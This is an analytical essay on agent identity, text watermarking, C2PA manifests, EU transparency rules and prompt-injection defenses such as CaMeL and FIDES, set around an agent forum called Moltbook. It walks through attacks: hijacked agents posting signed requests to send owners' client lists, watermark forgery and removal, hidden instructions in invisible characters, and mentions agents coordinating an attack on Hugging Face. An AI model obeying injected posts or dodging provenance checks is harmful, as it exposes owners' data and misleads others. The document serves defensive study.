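The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Companies also answered a separate NIST request about agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found broad agreement in their responses that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of the companies that called for agent credentials also sell identity services.

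On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in Booth's (2026) post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. They would give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record of its actions that it can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they cover both consumer and company agents, and that NIST admits current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. That autumn, the page for NCCoE's project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed it as soliciting comments ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI). A platform like Moltbook therefore had principles to follow, but no tested design from NIST.

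### Should every agent have a traceable owner?

Shambaugh argues for traceable owners by comparing the attack on him with an error in the press coverage of it. Ars Technica published quotes that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologized and the publication retracted the article. Nobody could hold MJ Rathbun's operator accountable in the same way. Shambaugh wants laws that make operators liable for their agents and require platforms to enforce traceability. He argues that safety rules at AI companies aren't enough because people can run openly available models on their own computers. A rule for platforms would cover those agents too, since they still need a platform to post on.

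A platform that records who owns its agents can leak the owners' identities. Moltbook exposed owners' names, X handles and email addresses within days of its launch. A separate organization could verify the owners' identities instead, give the platform only a random identifier for each owner, and reveal a name only if a court ordered it. This would protect owners if the platform leaked its data, but hackers would have a strong reason to target the organization.

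Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals, because websites could use such keys to track people. They recommend keys that represent a company or a role. This is sensible for privacy, but it means Web Bot Auth can't provide the traceability Shambaugh wants.

Some owners have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who uses an agent to publish evidence of wrongdoing. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. Requiring a court order to identify owners would protect them from an angry crowd, but it would do little for someone whose own government wants to silence them. Platforms could reduce the conflict by letting anonymous agents post and asking for a traceable owner only for riskier actions, such as sending thousands of private messages.

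Signatures could also let a few large companies decide which agents may use the web. Cloudflare and Google employees wrote the main Web Bot Auth draft, and Cloudflare also checks signatures for websites. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that anyone can publish a key without asking permission, and they write that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender. But they let each website decide how to handle unsigned requests. Website operators struggling with spam will be tempted to admit only the signers they know, which would favor big companies even if nobody intended it.

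### Why Sybil accounts persist

Tracing an agent to its owner doesn't limit how many agents that owner can run, and owners who can't be traced can keep coming back under new names. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol doesn't stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. They wrote it for honest operators who want websites to recognize their bots.

Limits on each account don't help much if accounts are free. Under Moltbook's limit of three posts on an agent's first day, repeating the flood of 4,999 posts would take 1,667 new accounts, which a simple program could register. If every account cost a dollar, the flood would cost $1,667, while an owner with one agent would pay a dollar. The fee would probably discourage people who only want karma, but it wouldn't stop a thief who expects to empty a single cryptocurrency wallet worth $20,000. An attacker has a reason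 to add accounts as long as the next one is likely to bring in more than it costs.

A platform can also make identities scarce by giving each person only one. It could then apply the limit of three posts to each owner, however many agents they have. The platform wouldn't need to know the owners' names, but somebody would have to check that no one had registered twice. People could still sell or lend their identities.

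Damon proposes that agents vouch for one another, so that newcomers have to earn trust. But fake accounts can vouch for one another too. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, and members can vouch as often as they like, an attacker who gets three fake accounts admitted can use them to admit any number of others.

The platform could allow each member to vouch only twice. Each new account would then use up three vouches and add only two, so the attacker's supply would shrink. The three fake accounts could admit three more before fewer than three of the attacker's accounts were able to vouch. But the limit also applies to honest members, so a forum that began with 1,000 agents could never admit more than about 2,000 others.

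To keep growing, the forum would have to give members new vouches, perhaps as a reward for months of good behavior. That would slow an attacker down, but a language model can write friendly, useful comments from hundreds of accounts for months at little cost, and the attacker doesn't have to misuse any of the accounts until they receive the vouches.

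## Marks carried in the text: watermarks and signed manifests

Suppose TideTable posts a file-backup guide on Moltbook. A second agent copies two of its paragraphs into a GitHub comment, and a third summarizes that comment for its owner. Moltbook's record of who wrote the guide stays on Moltbook. Even if TideTable signed the post, nobody can check the signature against the two paragraphs alone, because the signature covers the whole text. By the time the advice reaches the third agent's owner, nothing connects it to TideTable.

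A mark inside the text could travel with it. One kind is a watermark, a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's word choices. Another is a signed manifest, a record of the text's origin that software attaches to it, sometimes in invisible characters.

### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the best-known text watermarks in 2023. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then picks one at random, favoring high scores. As *WaterJudge* (2024) describes the watermark, before each pick the software hashes the previous token, uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. The lists change with each new token, so a reader notices nothing odd.

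The bonus matters most when more than one word is likely. If a green word and a red one are equally likely, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of the green word from 50% to 88%. If a red word has a 99% chance, the same bonus only lowers that to 93%. The watermark is therefore weak in text that has just one correct wording, such as a command or a web address, and these are often the parts that do the damage in an attack on an agent.

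To test a text, software works out the lists again, counts the green tokens and computes

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

*T* is the number of tokens tested, *g* is the number that are green, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Without a watermark, about *γT* tokens should be green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count if each token is an independent draw, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) assumes. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses *z* = 4 as its detection threshold.

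If *γ* is 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 30 / 7.07 = 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would have at least that many green tokens. If 20 of 30 tokens are green, *z* is only 1.8, although the green share is slightly higher. About one in 20 unmarked texts of that length would have at least 20 green tokens. A 30-token comment would need 26 to pass the threshold, so the test is inconclusive for most short comments.

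Even with longer texts, rare false alarms add up. At a false positive rate of one in 30,000, a scan of the 16.6 million posts and comments on Moltbook in March would wrongly flag about 550 if none had a watermark. The real rate may be higher. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the *z* test produces more false positives than expected, partly because the green list is exactly the same size each time, so the tokens' colors aren't quite independent.

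Repetition breaks the same assumption. The same pair of tokens always gets the same color, so a spam post that repeats a phrase also repeats its colors. A ten-token phrase has a 17% chance of containing at least seven green tokens. If it has exactly seven and a post repeats it 20 times, 140 of 200 tokens are green and *z* is 5.7, even if a person typed every word. A detector can avoid this by counting each distinct pair only once.

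### Rewording and forgery

Replacing one word can change the color of two tokens, the new one and the one after it. Suppose 75% of the tokens in a 200-token post are green, which gives a *z* of 7.1. If an agent rewords the post and keeps half of the token pairs, *z* falls to about 3.5 and the watermark goes undetected. A complete rewrite removes it. If the rewriting agent's model adds its own watermark, the watermark in the text now identifies that model.

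Watermarks can weaken even without an attacker. Rewording weakens them, and in the AgentWorm tests, models reworded plain text slightly each time they passed it on. Quoting weakens them too. Sixty tokens quoted from the same post would have a *z* of about 3.9 on their own, but a comment containing them and 400 unmarked tokens would have a *z* of about 1.4.

An easier way to avoid the watermark is to run an open model on one's own computer. The software that runs the model adds the bonus, so the person running it can leave the bonus out.

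Models trained on watermarked text can reproduce traces of the watermark. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* reports a *z* as high as 20 for text from the original model and around 6 for text from models trained on watermarked text. The paper's aim was to detect whether somebody had trained on a model's output, but for anyone tracing a post, a positive test may point to a model that never wrote it. With half the vocabulary green, *z* can't exceed √*T* for a text of *T* tokens, so a score of 20 needs at least 400 tokens.

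Forging a watermark can be simple. *WaterJudge* points out that anyone who knows the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and the hash function can compute the lists. It suggests that developers could agree on one convention so that anyone could check text from many models. But an attacker can also use the lists to choose green words and make a hostile post look as if it came from a well-known model.

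A developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash. Readers then depend on the developer to run the test. If the developer offers the test to everyone, attackers can keep rewording a text and resubmitting it until they get the result they want.

The secret key doesn't protect the text from small changes either. If 140 of 200 tokens are green and an attacker changes "safe" to "unsafe", *z* falls from 5.7 to 5.4 at worst. A detector would still attribute the text to the right model, even though the advice is now the opposite of what the model wrote.

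### What a C2PA manifest contains

A signed manifest can reveal changes to content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed the best-known standard for manifests, largely for photographs, video and other media files. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains how software builds a manifest. The software first records statements about the content, called assertions, such as how it was made. It then bundles these into a claim and signs the claim with the signer's credential. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest.

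The software ties the manifest to a particular text by including a hash of that text. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If TideTable's owner signs the backup guide this way and somebody changes one word, the hashes no longer match.

Plain text, unlike an image file, has no room for data beyond its characters, so C2PA stores the manifest in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between versions of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that C2PA translates each byte of the manifest into one selector. A 2,000-byte manifest therefore adds 2,000 invisible characters to a post, even if the visible text is a single sentence.

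In a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley argue that this use of variation selectors breaks the standard's rules, although the characters themselves are valid. They report that Unicode has abandoned earlier attempts to put such information into plain text. But they concede that the usual objection, interference with searching or displaying the text, is unlikely to apply to C2PA's design.

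Version 2.4 of the specification has two other methods, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page for a software library. The manifest goes in a visible block in source code and similar files, for example inside a comment, and in the HTML of a web page. The documentation for another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, says C2PA recommends the invisible method only where nothing else is practical. An agent's skill file could probably use the visible block, but a Moltbook post would need the invisible characters unless the site stored the manifest separately.

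C2PA also allows software to store manifests in an outside repository. This avoids putting hidden characters in the text, but a reader who finds a copied paragraph needs a way to look up the right manifest. Searching by the text's hash would work only for an exact copy.

### What happens when an agent copies the text

The invisible characters can survive copying and pasting if every program involved keeps them. Programs have a good reason to remove them, because an attacker can use the same 256 characters to encode instructions that a person can't see and a model may be able to read. A filter that removes every variation selector would block this attack, and would also delete legitimate manifests. It could instead keep selectors that form a valid manifest, but anyone can sign a manifest, and an assertion in it could contain a malicious instruction. It is safer for software to check the manifest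 and remove it before the model reads the text.

| What happens to TideTable's post | Watermark | Manifest in invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies all of it | Survives | Survives if every program keeps the characters |
| An agent quotes one paragraph | Gets weaker and may be undetectable | Gets left behind or no longer matches |
| Somebody changes one word | Barely changes | Reveals that the text has changed |
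| A filter removes invisible characters | Survives | Disappears |
| Another model rewords it | Fades or disappears | Probably disappears |

A missing mark is therefore poor evidence of anything, because the post may have lost it on the way or never had one. An attacker can also remove TideTable's manifest, change the text and attach a new manifest in their own name. A reader who checks that the manifest is valid but not who signed it would accept the changed post.

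### A model, a signer and a dangerous instruction

A watermark is evidence about which model produced the wording. It doesn't identify the account, the owner or the person who had the idea. It helps a little in judging whether a human composed a post, which signatures don't show. If an owner tells a model to repeat a prepared text word for word, each token is nearly certain, so the watermarking bonus has little effect. A strong watermark therefore suggests that the model had some freedom in choosing the words, though the owner may still have written the post and asked the model to rephrase it.

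A manifest is evidence of who signed the text if a trusted party has linked the signing credential to that person or company. If an AI company signs everything its models write, the manifest identifies the company but not the customer. A trusted time stamp can also prove that the text existed by a certain date, which would help against backdated posts, which are possible on Nostr.

Neither mark shows whether an agent should follow an instruction. An attacker can ask a watermarked model to write a friendly post recommending a harmful download and then sign the post, and both the watermark and the manifest will be valid. An agent that treats either mark as a reason to obey is easier to attack than one that ignores both.

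### Article 50 and the code of practice

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires many providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they're dealing with an AI. Article 50(4) requires some of the people and organizations using AI to label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

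Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a law amending the Act, delayed only one of the article's duties, the marking duty, and only for systems that were on the market before that date. Providers of those systems have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Newer systems had to comply from the start.

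The guidelines interpret the law but aren't binding. On 20 July, the European Commission approved only their content. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply after formal adoption in every language version. The page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

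Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Independent experts wrote the code, which gives its publication date as 10 June. The Commission has since confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, as the law firm Faegre Drinker reports in *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

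For most content, the code requires both signed, time-stamped metadata and a watermark. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that free-form text needs only one mark, because the code treats it as unable to carry metadata. Companies that follow the code therefore don't have to use C2PA's invisible characters, but they must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. The law firm Freshfields confirms that shorter texts need no watermark.

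That limit makes sense given how the green-list test works. If 65% of a text's tokens are green, *z* reaches 4 at about 178 tokens. But a command to install a harmful program and a sentence of encouragement easily fit in 50 tokens.

Providers must normally offer a free detection tool. PPC Land reports that the code lets them restrict the tool for text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, because text watermarks are less reliable. The restriction also makes it harder for attackers to test their forgeries, but an ordinary owner, or an agent about to read a post, may have no way to check text for a watermark. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Otherwise, somebody investigating an agent like MJ Rathbun, which switched between several companies' models, might have to try each company's tool.

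### Whether the law covers posts by agents

Providers probably have to mark most of the text that agents post. The European Commission says they must mark an agent's text if people can perceive it. Its guidelines exempt messages that only machines exchange and process, as long as no person sees them. People can read Moltbook's public posts, so the exemption shouldn't apply there, even though other agents are the main audience. It might apply to private messages between agents that no owner ever opens.

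Source code is also exempt, including comments that form part of it, as are actions that contain no generated content, such as a web request. Before the final code, GovAI, a research organization, had warned in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU* that people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for real human opinion. The guidelines seem to exempt an agent's upvotes from the marking duty, although votes help decide which posts other agents read.

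The rule on interaction goes further. Under the guidelines, providers should design agents, such as social network bots and coding agents, to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. This is close to the traceability Shambaugh wanted after MJ Rathbun's attack. But an agent can disclose only what it has been told, and its operator could have given it a false name. The marks won't help find the operator either, because the guidelines advise against processing information about a text's creator for marking.

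It is less clear who has to mark a post from an OpenClaw agent. The model company may supply only the model, and according to the guidelines, Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Open-source systems must comply, but open-source components that aren't complete AI systems are exempt, so the answer depends largely on which of these OpenClaw is. If the model company adds a watermark, OpenClaw's developers could rely on it. Owners who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no labelling duty.

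Moltbook has no duty under Article 50 to keep the marks. A platform that only hosts other people's text isn't responsible for marking it, and the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect them. AI companies that sign the code, by contrast, undertake to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when their systems turn marked content into something new, according to IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026). An agent that summarizes TideTable's guide might then pass on a record of the guide's origin, if Moltbook hadn't already removed it.

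## Agents that treat shared text as data, whoever signed it

Signatures and owner records don't help if an attacker has hijacked TideTable. They also don't help if TideTable quotes a hostile post to warn other agents, because the quoted instructions still reach those agents' models.

So an agent that reads posts needs a limit on what any post can make it do, whoever signed it. Developers can train the model to give posts little authority, or add software around it that blocks certain actions regardless of the model's output.

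### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's requests, then whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a Moltbook post. If a post conflicts with the user's request, the model should ignore the post. OpenAI took up related training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OffSeq's *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, the company is developing training environments that discourage agents from trusting unsanctioned instructions.

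An easier method is to mark the untrusted text in the prompt. Spotlighting separates instructions from data by adding special markers or encoding the data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows the request.

These methods look excellent when researchers test them against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead used attackers who adapted to each defense and had plenty of computing power and many attempts. These attackers broke 12 defenses, some of which were designed to stop users from misusing a model. The table gives the results for defenses against prompt injection.

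| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate detector | 71% |
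| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

Known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who collectively broke every case in a selected set. An automated search broke 69% of the same cases.

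The attackers in these tests could try repeatedly, and the automated ones sometimes saw the detector's confidence score, so these rates don't mean that 95% of hostile posts would work on a defended agent. An attacker posting on Moltbook gets very little feedback from strangers' agents, but can download OpenClaw for free, practice on a private copy, and publish only the version of the post that works. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop careless attackers.

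### Results in the 2026 system cards

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, success rates varied widely by setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

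Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's August update for GPT-5.6 separates direct attacks, which a user types, from indirect ones, which arrive through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the Sol version's failure rate as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. The indirect rate is the relevant one for Moltbook, since an injection in a post reaches the agent through a tool.

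This is progress, but tests would also often show zero successes in 129 scenarios if the true rate were 1% or 2%. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Small failure rates also add up for an agent that reads constantly. If 0.35% of posts are attacks, an agent that reads 500 posts a day encounters an average of 1.75 attacks daily. At a success rate of 3.77%, one would succeed about every 15 days. Most attacks on Moltbook are probably much weaker than OpenAI's test attacks, so the real interval should be longer. But there are many agents, and an attacker only has to compromise one that controls a well-funded wallet.

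### CaMeL plans before it reads

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes fail. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model with no tools.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes a flaw in that design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the flaw with a user who asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model has to, and a hostile line in them can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

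CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it needs the address, it asks the quarantined model to extract one from the notes.
3. The interpreter tags the address with its source. CaMeL calls such tags capabilities, and they can also record who may read a piece of data. Anything computed from the address inherits its history.
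4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the email. Otherwise it can ask the user.

The notes can't add a step, because the program existed before any model read them. For the same reason, CaMeL works poorly on requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the steps are in the list.

Somebody also has to write and update the policies, and users who get too many approval requests start clicking yes to everything. CaMeL's developers write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defenses, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design with static verification, which checks a program without running it.

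### FIDES and labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which chooses one step at a time so that it can change course as new information comes in. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

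When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Trusted and untrusted text together are untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U,

where ⊔ means "combined with". If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planning model by storing it in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it. The planner can also open the variable, but FIDES then treats all its later decisions as untrusted.

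Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, needs a trusted decision. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has a slightly looser rule that allows the call if the decision was trusted or if every recipient may read the data.

### A request to send a file

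Suppose an agent called Lookout runs on FIDES with this looser rule. Its owner's heartbeat checklist includes an instruction to email the owner a summary of new Moltbook posts. An attacker has hijacked TideTable and uses it to publish a signed post. In the post, the attacker claims that a popular backup program has stopped working and asks agents to send their owners' client lists to an outside address.

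| Step | Integrity | Who may read it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heartbeat delivers the owner's checklist | Trusted | Anyone | The planner starts work |
| Lookout fetches the posts | Untrusted | Anyone | The software puts them in a variable |
| The quarantined model summarizes them | Untrusted | Anyone | The software stores the summary in a second variable |
| The planner emails the second variable to the owner | Trusted decision, untrusted text | Anyone | The policy allows it |

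The quarantined model may well have fallen for TideTable's request, but it had no tool for sending anything.

Now suppose the checklist also requires Lookout to deal with anything urgent. The planner has to open the summary to find out what is urgent, and doing so makes the planner's context untrusted. If the summary includes TideTable's request and the planner obeys, it first opens the client list, which the policy allows because reading a file changes nothing. Only the owner may read that file, so the planner's context now carries that restriction too.

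The planner then tries to email the list to the attacker. The software blocks the call because the decision came from an untrusted context and the recipient isn't a permitted reader. TideTable's valid signature makes no difference, because neither check uses it.

### The harm that remains

The owner still gets an email claiming that the backup program has stopped working. The email comes from the owner's agent, so it may be more convincing than a post by a stranger. If the owner replies "Then uninstall it", Lookout will carry that out as a trusted instruction.

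Costa and colleagues don't count attacks that only change text as successful injections. They note that a hostile email could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary. On Moltbook, a similar attack might hide a genuine warning. A stricter policy could require the text of outgoing emails to be trusted, but then Lookout couldn't summarize Moltbook at all. It would be more practical for the software to add a line to the email with the source of each claim and a notice that nobody has checked the claims.

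False information can also misdirect an agent that follows a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with many branches, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can lead the agent to a malicious site without injecting any instruction.

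On Moltbook, the looser rule lets a hijacked planner repost a self-copying post, because the post contains only public text that any recipient may read. Requiring a trusted decision for every post would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from replying to anything it had read, and replying is most of what agents do there.

The labels also have to be correct. If an agent copies text from a post into its heartbeat file without its label, the agent will later read that text as a trusted instruction. FIDES avoids this by labelling stored data too. Moltbook's own heartbeat instructions come from a website, so a careful owner would label them untrusted, and agents could no longer simply obey them.

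Agents need to verify even the actions that appear to come from their owner. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant, which waited for a user's click before starting certain tasks but didn't check that the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one. FIDES and CaMeL both assume that whatever comes from the user is genuine.

### The cost in completed tasks

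Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. When Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES. With FIDES's policy checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the planner didn't stop every attack on its own.

The next table shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

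| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Across all 97 tasks, the ordinary agent completes about 82% and FIDES about 52%. This difference is consistent with Kolluri and colleagues' statement that FIDES and CaMeL can reduce task completion by up to 30%. Many of the failures occur because the policies work as intended. In several banking tasks, for example, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

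Better models recover some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But in *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep their memory between requests, labels stopped the four attacks out of 949 that had still succeeded and cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a much smaller drop, 8.6 percentage points, in a test where a simulated person approved some of the blocked actions.

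Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons understate the value of labels. An ordinary agent gets its high score by acting without permission, while a cautious owner would make it ask before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that each agent could finish without asking the owner. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before consequential actions finished 24% of tasks this way, FIDES 50%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59%. PRUDENTIA tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text unless it has to. The labels save the owner work because the agent has to ask only when a call breaks a policy. The argument is weaker for owners who approve everything automatically.

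PRUDENTIA also did well on imitation Reddit and GitLab sites, where the researchers labelled every forum post and issue untrusted. Attacks diverted ordinary agents in 36% to 61% of the Reddit tests, depending on the model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which completed at least as many tasks. However, the only tasks were to upvote a post or leave a comment, which the agent could do without reading the post, whereas Lookout's owner wants it to read posts.

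These defenses can also reduce performance and make agents more expensive to run. Foerster and colleagues' agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. *SPIDES* (2026), which tracks labels for browser agents, cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defense.

Groups of agents also face label creep. Once one agent has read restricted or untrusted text, its messages pass that label to others, until most of the group can do very little. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without language models. Direct connections between agents helped, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But no arrangement prevented the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to relax labels.

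### Signatures as evidence for a label

A verified signature could be a reason to relax a restriction. Costa and colleagues suggest something similar for email, where mail servers can authenticate the sender's address. They also describe a more detailed integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a text. When an agent combines two texts, it combines their lists.

Anyone who could write to Moltbook's database could have written an unsigned post there, and for a few days that meant anyone on the internet. A valid TideTable signature narrows the possibilities to whoever can use TideTable's key. The software can label the post accordingly when it checks the signature, before the model reads the post.

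Some evidence suggests that tracking origins in more detail lets agents complete more tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared a policy based on data provenance with the policy from FIDES, running each on AgentDojo's standard agent with a filter that limits which tools the agent can use. The agent completed 62.5% of tasks under the provenance policy and 33.2% under the FIDES policy. With the filter alone it completed 83.7%, but a filter of this kind let 20 attacks through in Costa and colleagues' tests.

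### Whether a trusted signer should get more authority

An agent that can never act on what others write can't do some useful work. If a colleague's agent sends Lookout ten small jobs and the text stays untrusted, the owner has to approve ten actions. With PRUDENTIA, the owner can approve the message once, and the agent then treats it as trusted. A rule that accepted signed messages from this colleague would remove even that approval. It would also keep out the thousands of accounts that anyone can register, much as GitHub's write-access check keeps strangers from starting a coding agent.

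The signature leaves out everyone who influenced the signer. If TideTable read 15 posts before writing its own, an accurate label would also list those 15 authors. TideTable's software could publish that list, but Lookout would have to trust software that somebody else controls, on an agent that may have been hijacked.

An agent that obeys a signer is also exposed to everyone that signer obeys. If every agent obeys five signers, up to 155 agents can influence Lookout within three steps (5 + 25 + 125). An attacker needs to hijack only one of them, and the most widely trusted agent is the best target.

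I think the case against giving signatures general authority is stronger, but a signature can safely authorize small choices. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a short list, which leaves little room for an attack. A policy could let a signed message from the colleague's agent pick one of three meeting times while blocking any file, address or command it contains. An attacker who hijacked that agent could then only make Lookout's owner turn up at the wrong time.

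### Meta's Rule of Two

Most people who run an agent at home won't write policies for every tool. Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, is much simpler. In one session, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities:

- processing untrusted text
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

If an agent needs all three, a person should supervise it. Willison had warned a few months earlier about nearly the same combination, which he called the "lethal trifecta".

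Lookout has all three. Its owner could follow the rule by running a separate agent for Moltbook, with no access to email, files or wallets. TideTable could still ask that agent for the client list, but the agent wouldn't have it.

The rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on a model's resistance to injection or on correct labels. But it is crude, since an agent with no private data can still repost a worm or publish a scam. Starting a new session also doesn't remove a hostile post's influence if the agent loads a file it wrote after reading that post.

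Other researchers accept a similar tradeoff. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. It would be hard to persuade people who installed OpenClaw for its broad access to accept that restriction.
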